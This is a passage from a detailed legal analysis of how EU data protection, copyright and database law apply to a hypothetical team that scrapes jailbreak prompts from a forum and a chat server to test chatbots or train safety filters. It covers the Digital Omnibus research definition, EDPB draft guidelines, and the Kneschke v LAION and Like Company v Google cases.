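The Commission's data omnibus would give the EU a statutory definition too, in a new Article 4(38) of the GDPR. The definition begins with "any research which can also support innovation" and gives technological development and demonstration as examples (quoted in Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

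The Commission's definition of research begins with "any research", which isn't very informative. The conditions that follow correspond closely to three of the EDPB's six factors: ethics, objectives and contribution to knowledge. The definition omits method, verifiability and independence. The last two cause the most trouble for a red-teaming start-up, so the Commission's version would make such a start-up's position noticeably easier.

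Recital 159 already includes privately funded research and technological development in scientific research, so EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* is only partly fair in describing the Commission's text as an attempt to expand the definition. But moving these ideas from a recital into an article, without the EDPB's other conditions, would give companies a firmer basis for claiming research status.

The member states first dropped the definition and then brought it back. In April 2026 the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs the negotiations, proposed a version based on principles. The explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), lists these principles as independence, contribution to the public interest and wellbeing, development of scientific knowledge, a systematic and ethical method, and transparency with verifiable results. This version restores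 the three factors that the Commission left out.

The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), adds in a recital that independence does not prevent private bodies, including small firms, from commissioning or carrying out research. The controller would have to justify calling the work research case by case. According to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Czech industry association AAVIT, Germany and seven other countries asked for more time in June, and the Council took the item off its agenda.

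The member states agreed their position on 21 October, evidently with the research definition still in the package. Five weeks later, the *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* from Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate and asked for further changes to the definition. The October wording may differ from the June draft on points that matter in borderline cases, such as whether a project that lacks one of the principles can still qualify. Under the EDPB's draft, it can if the controller makes a good enough argument.

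These texts' drafters borrowed from each other, so the resemblance between the texts is less reassuring than it looks. The EDPB cites the Commission's proposed definition among its sources, and two of its factors repeat the proposal's wording almost exactly. The Council's presidency then drew on the EDPB's draft. Hogan Lovells warns in *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026) that the EDPB may have to revisit parts of its guidance if the final law differs.

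### Objections and rival definitions

Science Europe supports having a definition but wants it to depend on the activity's nature and methods, not on its expected contribution to innovation. It also wants the definition to cover basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Including reproducibility research matters to evaluators who rerun old prompts, because it isn't obvious that a faithful repeat adds to knowledge or applies it "in novel ways", even when the result is useful. A sensible reading would count such repeats, since finding that an old weakness has gone adds to knowledge, but clearer wording would remove the doubt.

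EARE (2026), an alliance that campaigns for researchers' access to data, also has reservations about the definition, although it supports the package's aim of simplifying the law. Members of the European Parliament have proposed 22 amendments to the definition, by Wolters Kluwer's count. Four would delete it. Wyber, who writes for a campaign representing libraries, universities and researchers, objects that deletion would leave regulators and courts to decide case by case, and so leave researchers with the uncertainty they already have.

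The Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree on how to define research. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, bases her definition on the OECD's description of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and drop the sentence about commercial interests. Her amendment suggests that there is less agreement on including commercial research than the broad agreement Wolters Kluwer describes. Her version would probably suit the university and the non-profit evaluator, but leave the start-up worse off than under the EDPB's draft.

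Several amendments deal with AI directly. One from the liberal Renew group would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI models can be a topic of scientific research if the work meets the general conditions. Some members on the far left and far right want to exclude AI development, training or optimisation. Depending on the wording, an independent evaluator that only tests other companies' models might escape such an exclusion, but a team that used its corpus to train a jailbreak filter would be more likely to fall under it.

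### Why a GDPR definition could affect copyright law

Copyright law uses the term "scientific research" without defining it, both in the description of a research organisation and in the mining exception. Wyber argues that a definition in the GDPR could become a reference point for other EU laws, and notes that the Commission is already consulting on a harmonised copyright exception for research, which would need such a definition. Judges could also consult the GDPR definition in cases like LAION's, where they have to decide what research is.

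The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses EU copyright law's definition of a research organisation to help decide which researchers may request data from very large platforms.

The definitions in Article 4 of the GDPR apply "for the purposes of this Regulation", so a court in a copyright case could take guidance from one but would not have to follow it. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* found that even within the omnibus, the Commission's proposal defined scientific research one way for the GDPR and another for the Data Act, an EU law on access to data.

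A broad GDPR definition of scientific research would also leave the copyright rules on profit and corporate control unchanged. It could help a non-profit evaluator show that safety testing is scientific research, and so that research is its primary goal. The start-up would still distribute its profits, so it could become a research organisation only if the EU amended the Copyright Directive.

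## Collecting and keeping personal data under the GDPR

Most posts in the invented corpus are personal data, so the team has GDPR duties from before collection starts until it has deleted or anonymised them all. Much of the detailed advice on these duties comes from two EDPB drafts, the April guidelines on scientific research and the July guidelines on web scraping.

The duties fall on the controller, which in research is normally the institution, with its staff acting under its authority. The EDPB makes an exception for an independent researcher with no affiliation, so a hobbyist with a jailbreak corpus would be personally responsible. An AI developer normally becomes a controller if it helps decide a study's purpose and how the study uses the data, but not merely by funding the study.

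### The impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks a project creates for the people whose data it uses. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one if those risks are likely to be high. Oh and colleagues consider it effectively mandatory for AI research on social media data, because such research usually shows several recognised signs of high risk, including large-scale processing, combined datasets and new technology. Twelve thousand posts may not be large-scale, but the team combines two sources and runs the posts through commercial chatbots, so it would struggle to defend going without an assessment.

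The assessment must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. An AI company could match a posted jailbreak to its own logs and close the poster's account, or an employer could recognise a username that the poster also uses elsewhere. A chatbot may also invent damaging claims about people named in prompts.

Oh and colleagues treat the assessment as a document that changes with the project. A team that planned to keep its corpus private should therefore revise the assessment before sharing the data. They also cite advice from the UK's data protection regulator that a full impact assessment covers everything in a legitimate-interest assessment, so the team doesn't need to write both.

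### Choosing a legal basis

A team needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before it collects personal data. Consent suits a contest, where the organiser can ask entrants when they sign up, but rarely scraping, where the team has no prior contact with the people who posted the data. According to the EDPB, people who publish something on an open web page don't thereby consent to scraping, even if the site has no robots.txt file.

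The public-interest task in Article 6(1)(e) is the natural legal basis for a public university to process personal data. The task must be based in EU or national law, but that law can authorise research in a field without prescribing how to do it. The EDPB gives Finland's data protection act and Sweden's law on higher education as examples. Private bodies can also use this basis if such a law covers their work, but a non-profit can't create a public-interest task by writing one into its mission statement. A mandate from a country outside the European Economic Area, such as the United States, doesn't count.

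The non-profit evaluator and the start-up will usually need to rely on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f), as their legal basis. Public authorities can't use it for their official tasks, so a government AI institute would have difficulty finding a legal basis for its research without a suitable law to support it.

The Commission's data omnibus included a legitimate-interest basis specifically for AI. According to Truth on the Market, the Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026 deleted it. For now, every team that relies on legitimate interest has to pass the ordinary legitimate-interest test.

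### What the scraping draft covers

The scraping draft is the closest thing to official advice on building a scraped corpus. It covers only private organisations that scrape outside sources to train generative AI, hire someone else to do so, or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped. Training includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. The draft doesn't cover public bodies, or data brokers that don't intend to train models themselves. The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the draft.

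An evaluator that only runs prompts on other companies' models trains nothing, so the draft does not cover it. Whether the draft covers a safety filter depends on how the filter works.

| Use of the corpus | Within the draft's scope? | Can the team later undo its use of one post? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing chatbots | No | Largely, by deleting the post and the replies to it |
| Training a filter that only labels prompts | Probably not, because the filter generates nothing | Not easily, since the filter has already learned from the post |
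| Fine-tuning a chatbot to refuse jailbreaks | Yes, if a private organisation does it | Not easily, and the chatbot might also repeat the post |

The GDPR applies to all three uses, and a regulator would probably reason about users' expectations in much the same way for each, but the later risks differ. Much of the draft concerns models that memorise and repeat personal data, and the difficulty of removing data from a trained model. Neither problem arises when an evaluator runs a prompt on a finished chatbot, provided the AI company doesn't train on the prompts it receives. An evaluation-only corpus should therefore do better in the balancing test than a training set made of the same posts.

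The EDPB has given improving threat detection in an information system as an example of a possible legitimate interest, and a jailbreak filter comes close to that. But a company can't assume it may train a commercial filter on posts it collected for research. The GDPR makes it easy to reuse data for research, but not to reuse research data for other purposes, so the company would first have to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

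### The legitimate-interest test for the non-profit's corpus

If the non-profit evaluator builds the invented corpus, it must pass all three steps of the test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) are the general guidance on the test. The Board adopted a final version on 10 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The evaluator first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and not speculative. "Making AI safer" is too vague, but "measuring how often three named chatbots give in to jailbreaks that people are using this year" is precise and describes a real interest. The EDPB accepts that scientific research can be a legitimate interest, whether or not it is commercial. The evaluator should pass this step easily.

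The second step, necessity, requires that the data serve the purpose and that no equally effective method intrude less on people. Invented prompts would intrude less, but they wouldn't show how well chatbots withstand the jailbreaks in circulation, so the evaluator has a good reason to collect real ones. It has less reason to collect everything that comes with them. Usernames help it notice that fifty prompts come from one person, but a code for each poster would do that just as well. The month of posting is probably as useful as the exact time.

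The evaluator also does not need every user's posts. In Shen and colleagues' corpus, only about one account in nine had posted a jailbreak. An evaluator that wants ordinary prompts for comparison can write them or use prompts from people who agreed to share theirs.

Collecting data from the chat server is harder to justify. If the same jailbreaks also appear on the open forum, the evaluator doesn't need to copy them from the server. The evaluator would have to show that the server contains important jailbreaks it can't find elsewhere.

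The last step is balancing. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* reports that most controllers in an EDPB case digest went wrong here. The Board often gives significant weight to genuine scientific research because it benefits society, and an evaluator can argue this more strongly if it publishes its results than if only one developer sees them. The evaluator must weigh that benefit against the posters' control over what they wrote, the harm they might suffer if someone identified them, and their reasonable expectations. The Board also worries that people who feel watched will censor themselves.

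Three examples in the scraping draft show how the EDPB thinks about expectations and balance:

- **Example 4:** A person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells users that it may happen. This person can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data for AI development.
- **Example 5:** A platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, and states that it doesn't allow AI development with its users' data. Its users can't reasonably expect scraping for that purpose.
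- **Example 7:** A developer trains a text model only on freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public. It leaves out copyright works whose owners object to mining, limits what the model can memorise and repeat, helps people to exercise their rights, and names its sources. It would generally pass the balancing test.

The invented forum falls between Examples 4 and 5. It has a robots.txt file, but no CAPTCHA and no statement to users about AI. It doesn't match Example 7 either, partly because the robots.txt file might count as an objection to data mining under copyright law.

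The login on the chat server is a bigger problem. The Board lists leaving out login-only data among the measures that can reduce the impact on people and so help a developer pass the test, but it does not ban collecting such data. In another of the draft's examples, a company collects data from a closed group of 5,000 people, and the Board concludes only that the company should inform each of them. Still, people who post behind a login have some reason to think that only other members will read their posts. That expectation is very clear if they have also asked members not to spread the prompts, as some posters did in the corpus of Shen and colleagues.

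An evaluator that fails the balancing test can add protective measures and repeat the test. These measures must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so writing an impact assessment does not count. The evaluator could open an opt-out list before collection begins, or promise to honour every objection without asking for reasons.

With measures like these, the forum posts would probably pass, although the robots.txt file makes this less certain. The server posts would probably fail unless they include important jailbreaks that exist nowhere else. Even then, the evaluator would do better to ask the members first.

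### The conflict over robots.txt

Copyright law may let a qualifying university mine the forum for research even though the site's robots.txt file bars crawlers. But the EDPB advises AI developers to exclude sites that use a robots.txt file, a CAPTCHA or a similar barrier to clearly object to scraping. It also treats a robots.txt ban as evidence that users may not expect scraping.

Both positions can be right because the laws protect different people. The copyright exception limits what rightholders can forbid, while the GDPR protects the posters and the people they mention. Oh and colleagues make this point about the Hamburg decision on LAION, which dealt only with intellectual property and left data protection duties in place. The scraping draft doesn't cover public universities. A public university that relies on a public-interest task also doesn't have to pass the legitimate-interest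 test, though its use of the data must still be necessary and proportionate.

The conflict is sharper for a private non-profit that qualifies as a research organisation, because copyright law may let it ignore a robots.txt file that still counts in the balancing test as evidence of users' expectations. This evidence is often weak, since the file records the wishes of the site's owner, who may only want to reduce traffic, and few users ever look at it. The Board partly recognises this by treating scraping as less expected if users know about the restriction. The file should count for little if nobody on the forum has heard of it, but a promise on the sign-up page should count for a lot.

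The Board's advice to exclude such sites altogether is harder to defend. It appears under data minimisation, which concerns whether data are necessary for a purpose, and a robots.txt file doesn't show whether they are. If new jailbreaks tend to appear first on a forum that bars crawlers, an evaluation that leaves out that forum will be worse. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the Board acknowledges that some of its assessments are partly for other authorities and courts to make, but doesn't always adjust its requirements to match. The legal effect of a robots.txt file seems to be one of those assessments.

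A research organisation that collects data from such a site should at least record in its impact assessment why it needs that site and what users were told.

### Special-category data

Using special-category data requires both a legal basis and an exception to the prohibition in Article 9. Explicit consent is one such exception, but people who scrape data can rarely get it.

Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. They must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. On social media, the EDPB expects researchers to check the platform's settings and make sure that users chose to post publicly. In one of its examples, a psychology institute may collect health data from public profiles because profiles on that platform are public only if users actively make them so.

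This test fits a social network better than an old-fashioned forum, where every post is public and there is no setting to change. Someone who describes their own depression on such a forum has probably still made it public, but someone who does so on a login-only server has a good argument that they haven't. The exception also doesn't cover what people disclose about others, such as a parent's illness.

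The third possibility is a research exception in EU or national law, under Article 9(2)(j). The EDPB lists examples from Germany, France, Denmark, Finland, Italy and elsewhere, but stresses that it hasn't reviewed them. These exceptions vary widely. Germany's, for instance, applies only if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. An evaluator must show that the law covers its project and adopt the safeguards that law requires.

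Some sensitive data will end up in a scraped corpus whatever the team does. The Board's answer for AI developers draws on *GC and Others*, in which four people wanted Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. One link led to a report of a man's sentence for sexual assaults on minors, and another to an article about someone's work for the Church of Scientology. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-136/17* (2019), explains that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore has to check a link when someone asks for its removal, but does not have to examine the whole web in advance. However, European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) notes that nobody ever established which exception to the ban Google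 had been using.

The EDPB thinks this reasoning can help an AI developer under four conditions:

1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The developer collects special-category data only incidentally and doesn't intend to process them.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the material includes such data, and so to avoid collecting them.
4. The developer does what it can to stop the data from spreading. This includes filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data once it identifies them, and testing what the model reveals.

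An evaluator that deliberately keeps sensitive prompts fails the second condition, even if it has a good reason, such as testing whether a chatbot will guess a named person's sexuality. Once the evaluator labels such a prompt and puts it in a test set, the processing is intentional. The same is true if it finds a prompt it collected by accident and decides not to delete it.

The evaluator may also fail the first and third conditions. A jailbreak corpus is a small collection that somebody chose, unlike a search engine's indiscriminate index of the web. A few people could read 12,000 posts in a couple of weeks, so the evaluator can hardly argue that it cannot know what it holds. It can usually avoid the problem by replacing the real person in the prompt with an invented one.

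The four conditions apply only to special-category data. The Board doesn't extend them to the criminal-offence data that Article 10 covers, and it warns that the ruling doesn't create a general exemption from that article. A private evaluator without specific legal authorisation should therefore delete accusations against identifiable people when it finds them.

### Research safeguards and minimisation

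Article 89 requires safeguards from anyone who uses personal data for scientific research. For research that meets this requirement, other parts of the GDPR relax the rules on reuse, storage, notice, erasure and objection. Article 89 isn't a legal basis for using the data, and these exceptions don't apply to a project that doesn't count as scientific research.

The first safeguard is to use no more personal data than the research needs. The EDPB wants researchers to work with anonymous data if possible and pseudonymised data otherwise. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. An evaluator often can't anonymise a jailbreak, because changing its wording may stop it from working. But the evaluator can still replace usernames with codes, keep the list of codes elsewhere, and filter out phone numbers and email addresses. The evaluator can often replace names inside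 prompts too. A request to defame a fictional mayor will usually test the same chatbot safeguard as a request to defame a real one, unless the study is about how chatbots treat real people.

Other safeguards depend on the risk. The Board suggests ethical review, confidentiality obligations for staff, and secure systems in which researchers can analyse data without downloading them.

Personal data must also be accurate, but accuracy depends on the data's purpose. A corpus meant to show what people posted is accurate if it reproduces their posts and dates correctly, even if the posts contain invented claims. The scraping draft recommends reliable sources such as government registers, but these are of little use to somebody studying jailbreaks. The evaluator should clearly label chatbot replies as machine output, so that nobody mistakes a false claim about a real person for a fact.

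### Telling people

Under Article 14, a team that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month. The team can replace individual notice with a public statement if contacting people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns that organisations not doing research should not routinely rely on this exception.

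The exception to the duty to inform people is limited, even for researchers. Whether it applies depends on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. The EDPB's research draft mentions datasets more than ten years old, whereas an evaluator wants jailbreaks from the current year. The team also has usernames, so it may be able to contact people by private message on both platforms. In the EDPB's psychology example, the institute informs people through the social media platform.

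The hypothetical team should therefore expect to message the server's members individually. A public notice is easier to defend for the forum if it has thousands of posters and limits bulk messages. Posting the notice on the forum would reach more of those posters than putting it on the team's own website.

The public statement should cover the purpose, the legal basis, the types of data, the sources and people's rights. As good practice, the Board also suggests a searchable list of the scraped web addresses. For a small forum, this could expose the usernames that the team had removed, because the list would lead readers to the original posts. Naming only the forum and the period of collection would be safer.

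Posters might change their behaviour if they know about the study. The Board allows researchers to withhold individual notice if it would seriously impair the research, for instance by introducing bias, but only where strictly necessary and with extra safeguards. The risk of bias could justify delaying notice until collection is over, but it is a poor reason for never giving notice, since posters can no longer bias a finished dataset.

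Contest organisers have less freedom because they collect data directly from entrants. If they expect to reuse the entries for research, the European Data Protection Board does not want them to delete the entrants' contact details and so become unable to inform them. Keeping those details is in tension with data minimisation, but organisers can store them in a separate file.

### Keeping and reusing the corpus

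Controllers must normally delete personal data when they no longer need them for the original purpose. Researchers may keep them longer, including for peer review and to check results. They may also keep data for future studies if they can name at least a specific area of research, but the EDPB doesn't accept storage for research in general. "Testing whether later versions of these chatbots resist the same jailbreaks" should be specific enough, and such tests are foreseeable because developers often release new versions.

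The team must set a storage period, or the criteria for one, before it starts. Oh and colleagues give the example of five years for processed datasets and two for raw data from a platform. The invented team could delete the original posts sooner, once it has extracted and checked the prompts. It should also review from time to time whether it still needs the list of codes.

Under the GDPR, reusing personal data for research is presumed compatible with the purpose it was collected for. A chatbot operator that recorded conversations to run its service can therefore use them to study jailbreaks, or give them to a university for that purpose, without first testing compatibility. The operator and the university each still need a legal basis, and an Article 9 exception for any sensitive data. The operator can often keep its original basis if that was legitimate interest, but if it was consent,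 the operator has to check what users agreed to.

### Objections and erasure

People can object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing based on a public-interest task or legitimate interest. Someone whose posts were collected might explain that colleagues know the username, or that an AI company has already suspended the account. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the processing is for research, the controller can also refuse when the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB would let a private body use this research exception if its legitimate interest coincides with a public one and it shows that it strictly needs the data.

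Under a separate research exception, the controller can refuse a request for erasure if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In one of the Board's examples, an institute studying the history of a piece of open-source software refuses to remove a developer's old first name, because the study has to record who worked on the software at each point.

That reasoning would seldom help the invented team. The Board considers serious impairment less likely when a dataset covers many people, and the results from 12,000 posts will hardly change if a few are deleted. The team would have a better case for keeping the post if one person had written most of the jailbreaks that worked. Otherwise it should delete the post, along with any replies that contain the person's data, and record how many items it removed so others can still interpret the published results.

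National law can narrow or strengthen these rights. Denmark, Finland and Italy have research exceptions to some of them, and other laws may give people stronger rights to object. A team that collects posts from several countries should check which national rules apply before it tells the people who wrote them what they can demand.

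## Copyright, database rights and the text-and-data-mining exceptions

A team that meets all its GDPR duties still needs a right to copy what other people wrote, because copyright and data protection can cover different texts. A plainly written post about a parent's illness is full of personal data but may not be original enough for copyright. An inventive script by an untraceable author may be under copyright even if it contains no personal data.

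### Which prompts copyright protects

In the EU, copyright protects a text if it is its author's own intellectual creation, meaning the author made free and creative choices in writing it. This applies regardless of the text's literary quality or whether the author intended to misuse a chatbot.

The Court of Justice applied this test to very short texts in *Infopaq* (2009). Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles for its customers' keywords and stored each keyword with the five words on either side. The Court held that copying such an eleven-word extract could infringe copyright if the extract expressed the journalist's intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether it did. Copyright doesn't protect single words, so the creativity must lie in their choice, order and combination. The ruling doesn't set a length threshold, so a shorter text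 might pass the test and many longer ones would fail.

A one-line request such as "Write a phishing email to a bank's customers" is almost certainly not original enough for copyright protection, because anyone who wanted that email would ask for it in much the same words. A team therefore needs no copyright exception to copy it.

A long jailbreak script with characters, a setting and dialogue will usually be original enough for copyright protection. It can be protected even if its author chose the words to get past a safeguard and not for their style. In *Brompton Bicycle* (2020), the Court of Justice held that copyright can protect an object with a technical function if its maker still had room for creative choices, and there are many ways to write a script that gets past the same safeguard. Copyright covers the script's wording but not the technique behind it. A test team could therefore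 write a new script using the same technique, although the team would no longer be testing the exact jailbreak that people are using.

The person who wrote such a script normally owns the copyright in it, even if they posted it anonymously. The forum usually gets only a licence to display it. Many people edit popular scripts, and each person who adds something original gains rights in the addition, while the first author keeps the rights in what remains of the original. If someone wrote the script at work, who holds the rights depends on national law. Dutch law normally treats the employer as the author, whereas in Germany the employee remains the author and the employer gets rights to use the text.

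Some jailbreaks contain strings that a computer program found by trying combinations of characters. No person chose those characters creatively, so copyright probably does not protect the string in the EU. The programmer has copyright in the search program but not in everything it produces. A fluent jailbreak that a chatbot wrote with little human direction is probably unprotected for the same reason, but a reader may not be able to tell it from a person's work. British law, unusually, treats the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author, though a random-looking string might not be original enough to qualify.

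Most of the 30,000 chatbot replies also have no owner, unless a chatbot repeats something that a person wrote. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its chatbot had reproduced. According to the editorial headnotes to LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), the operator is liable for such output when the prompts are simple, but control can pass to a user who provokes the output. A jailbreak meant to make a chatbot reproduce lyrics closely resembles provocation, so an evaluator who studies this weakness might be liable for the resulting copies. The case is on appeal.

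The team can't settle these questions for 12,000 posts one at a time, so it should assume that some of the posts have copyright owners and look for an exception that covers the whole set.

### The forum's database right

The forum's owner may have a separate right in the collection of posts. The 1996 Database Directive gives a database right to whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years, the holder can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the database.

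Investment in creating a database's contents doesn't count towards the database right. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that a racing body could not rely on what it spent on drawing up its own lists of runners. The investment has to go into finding and collecting material that already exists, or into checking and presenting it. The owner of a large commercial forum has a reasonable claim, even though the posts don't exist until users write them there, because the users create the posts and the owner may spend a good deal on moderating them and making them searchable. Someone who runs a small forum using free software would find it harder to show a substantial investment.

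Even if the invented forum has a database right, the team might not be taking a substantial part of the database. If the forum holds two million posts, the team's share is below 1%. A small part can still be substantial in quality, but the Court measures this by how much the owner invested in that part, not by its value to the person taking it. The jailbreak posts therefore don't become a substantial part just because evaluators want them.

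Repeated collection is riskier, because systematically extracting even small parts of a database can infringe the right if it conflicts with the owner's normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms the owner's interests. A crawler that collects new jailbreaks every night could fall under this rule. The team's best defence is *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), in which the Court held that extraction infringes the right only if it threatens the owner's chance of recovering the investment. A jailbreak study is unlikely to do so, since it would probably not take many visitors away from a forum.

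The database right belongs only to people and companies with a base in the EU, which excludes American companies such as Reddit and Discord unless a European subsidiary made the investment. Copyright isn't limited in this way, because international treaties protect an American user's posts in Europe too.

### Articles 3 and 4 side by side

The 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 is for research organisations, while Article 4 is open to everyone but lets rightholders opt out.

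| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies and hobbyists |
| Purpose | Text and data mining for scientific research | Text and data mining for any purpose |
| Access | The user needs lawful access | The user needs lawful access |
| Rights reservation | Has no effect | Ends the exception if the rightholder expresses it properly |
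| Retention | For scientific research, including checking results | As long as necessary for text and data mining |
| Security | An appropriate level of security for the copies | No specific requirement |
| Computer programs | Does not cover them | Covers them |

Both exceptions apply to the database right as well as to copyright.

If a public university builds the invented corpus, it can rely on Article 3 and mine the forum despite the robots.txt file. The forum's owner may still take proportionate measures to protect the security and integrity of its network, for example by slowing down a crawler that overloads it. A start-up must rely on Article 4, so whether it may copy the posts could depend on the file.

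The retention rules also favour the university. It can keep the posts so that others can check its results, and it can probably keep them to rerun the same prompts on next year's chatbots as part of its research. To keep the posts, the start-up would have to argue that it still needs them for mining.

The row on computer programs could matter for posts that include code. A short snippet may not be original enough for copyright protection, but Article 3 wouldn't cover copying a substantial program pasted into a prompt. The university would have to rely on Article 4 for that part of the post and respect any opt-out.

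### *Kneschke v LAION*

The best-known European case on building a dataset under these exceptions concerned a single photograph. LAION, a German non-profit, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. *KI und Urheberrecht*, the press release from the appeal court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht), describes the dataset as a kind of table. LAION downloaded each image and used software to check whether it matched its description. If it did, LAION added the image's web address and description to the dataset, but not the image.

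The pictures LAION downloaded in 2021 included one by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who had licensed it to a photo agency. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the agency's website had by then prohibited the use of "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose, including scraping. PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports that Kneschke asked LAION to remove his photos and that LAION replied it held only links. He then sued over the download.

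On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a photographer's copyright claim against LAION, relying on Germany's version of Article 3 of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive. The court held that LAION's work counted as research because LAION had made the dataset available to scientists free of charge. It considered it irrelevant that LAION had no research project of its own and that companies could use the dataset too.

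The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. In its view, creating a dataset counts as research as long as it aims at future knowledge. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court saw the creation and publication of the dataset as a systematic, verifiable process for generating knowledge. The court also ruled that Germany's version of Article 4 covered the download, which the first court had left open, so LAION won under both exceptions.

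The court's reasoning on research favours an evaluator that builds a jailbreak corpus for others to study. The comparison is limited, however, because LAION's dataset contained links, whereas a jailbreak corpus normally contains full texts. The court also based its finding that LAION's purposes were non-commercial partly on the free release of its results, and safety researchers often have good reasons to restrict access. A non-profit with a restricted corpus could instead point to its statutes, or to the alternative conditions in German law, such as reinvesting all its profits in research.

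Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, and that LAION had compared only one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it produced the information that the picture and text matched.

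The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). That may not end the dispute, because the court has to refer open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, as Koch explained at the hearing.

### *Like Company v Google*

A Hungarian case on AI summaries of news articles has reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company runs news websites, one of which reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, its summary included invented details, such as the dimensions of a pool. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Like Company is relying on a separate EU right, which protects press publishers against certain online uses of their articles, rather than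 on copyright.

The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two of them about training AI models. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible. The Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) gives his two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

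In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) answered the questions anyway, for completeness. He thinks the Article 4 exception generally covers copying protected works to train a large language model, but warns that on hypothetical matters he sometimes gives "a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases.

The opinion isn't binding, and the Court hasn't ruled. The judges began deliberating in November and set no date for judgment. If they follow his main advice, they will leave the training questions unanswered, and his remarks on data mining will remain non-binding. A referral in Kneschke's case could then give the Court its next chance to interpret the exception.

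Szpunar's view conflicts with the ruling on song lyrics by the Munich court LG München I. The headnotes of that ruling state that the mining exception covers copies made to assemble training data, but not the training itself. The Hamburg appeal court ruled only on the preparatory work. These decisions all support applying the exception to an evaluator that collects jailbreaks, but they leave some doubt about whether it covers a start-up that then trains a filter on them.

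### What counts as an opt-out

Under Article 4, rightholders must reserve their rights expressly and in an appropriate way, which for material publicly available online means in a machine-readable form. The two Hamburg courts disagreed about whether the photo agency's ban, written in ordinary English, met this requirement.

In Kneschke v LAION, the Hamburg Regional Court thought that a website's ban on automated use, written in ordinary language, was probably machine-readable because software could interpret it. The court didn't rely on that view, since it decided the case under the research exception. The Higher Regional Court held that the ban failed because Kneschke had not shown that machines could understand it in the second half of 2021. The ban didn't mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer from the general wording that it covered mining.

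Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* describes the Hamburg approach as treating an opt-out as a declaration to people, and the Amsterdam approach as treating it as a protocol for machines. The December 2025 ruling moved Hamburg closer to the Amsterdam approach but doesn't require any particular format.

LAION's victory on this point offers a start-up little reassurance, because the appeal court judged the ban by what software could do in 2021. A language model can now read a website's terms without difficulty, so the same sentence might be a valid opt-out in 2026. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar likewise accepts a reservation in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably understand it. He also names robots.txt as a common way to opt out.

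The start-up has two arguments against the forum's robots.txt file. First, the file disallows crawling but doesn't mention mining. Second, Article 4 gives the opt-out to rightholders, and the copyright in the posts belongs to the users, who may never have seen the file. The forum's owner can reserve any database right of its own, but it is less clear that it can reserve the users' copyright on their behalf.

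The second argument is better, but risky to rely on. A court could find that users let the forum manage such matters when they accepted its terms, and Szpunar's support for robots.txt weakens the first argument. A start-up without permission should treat the robots.txt file as an opt-out and collect its jailbreaks from other sources.

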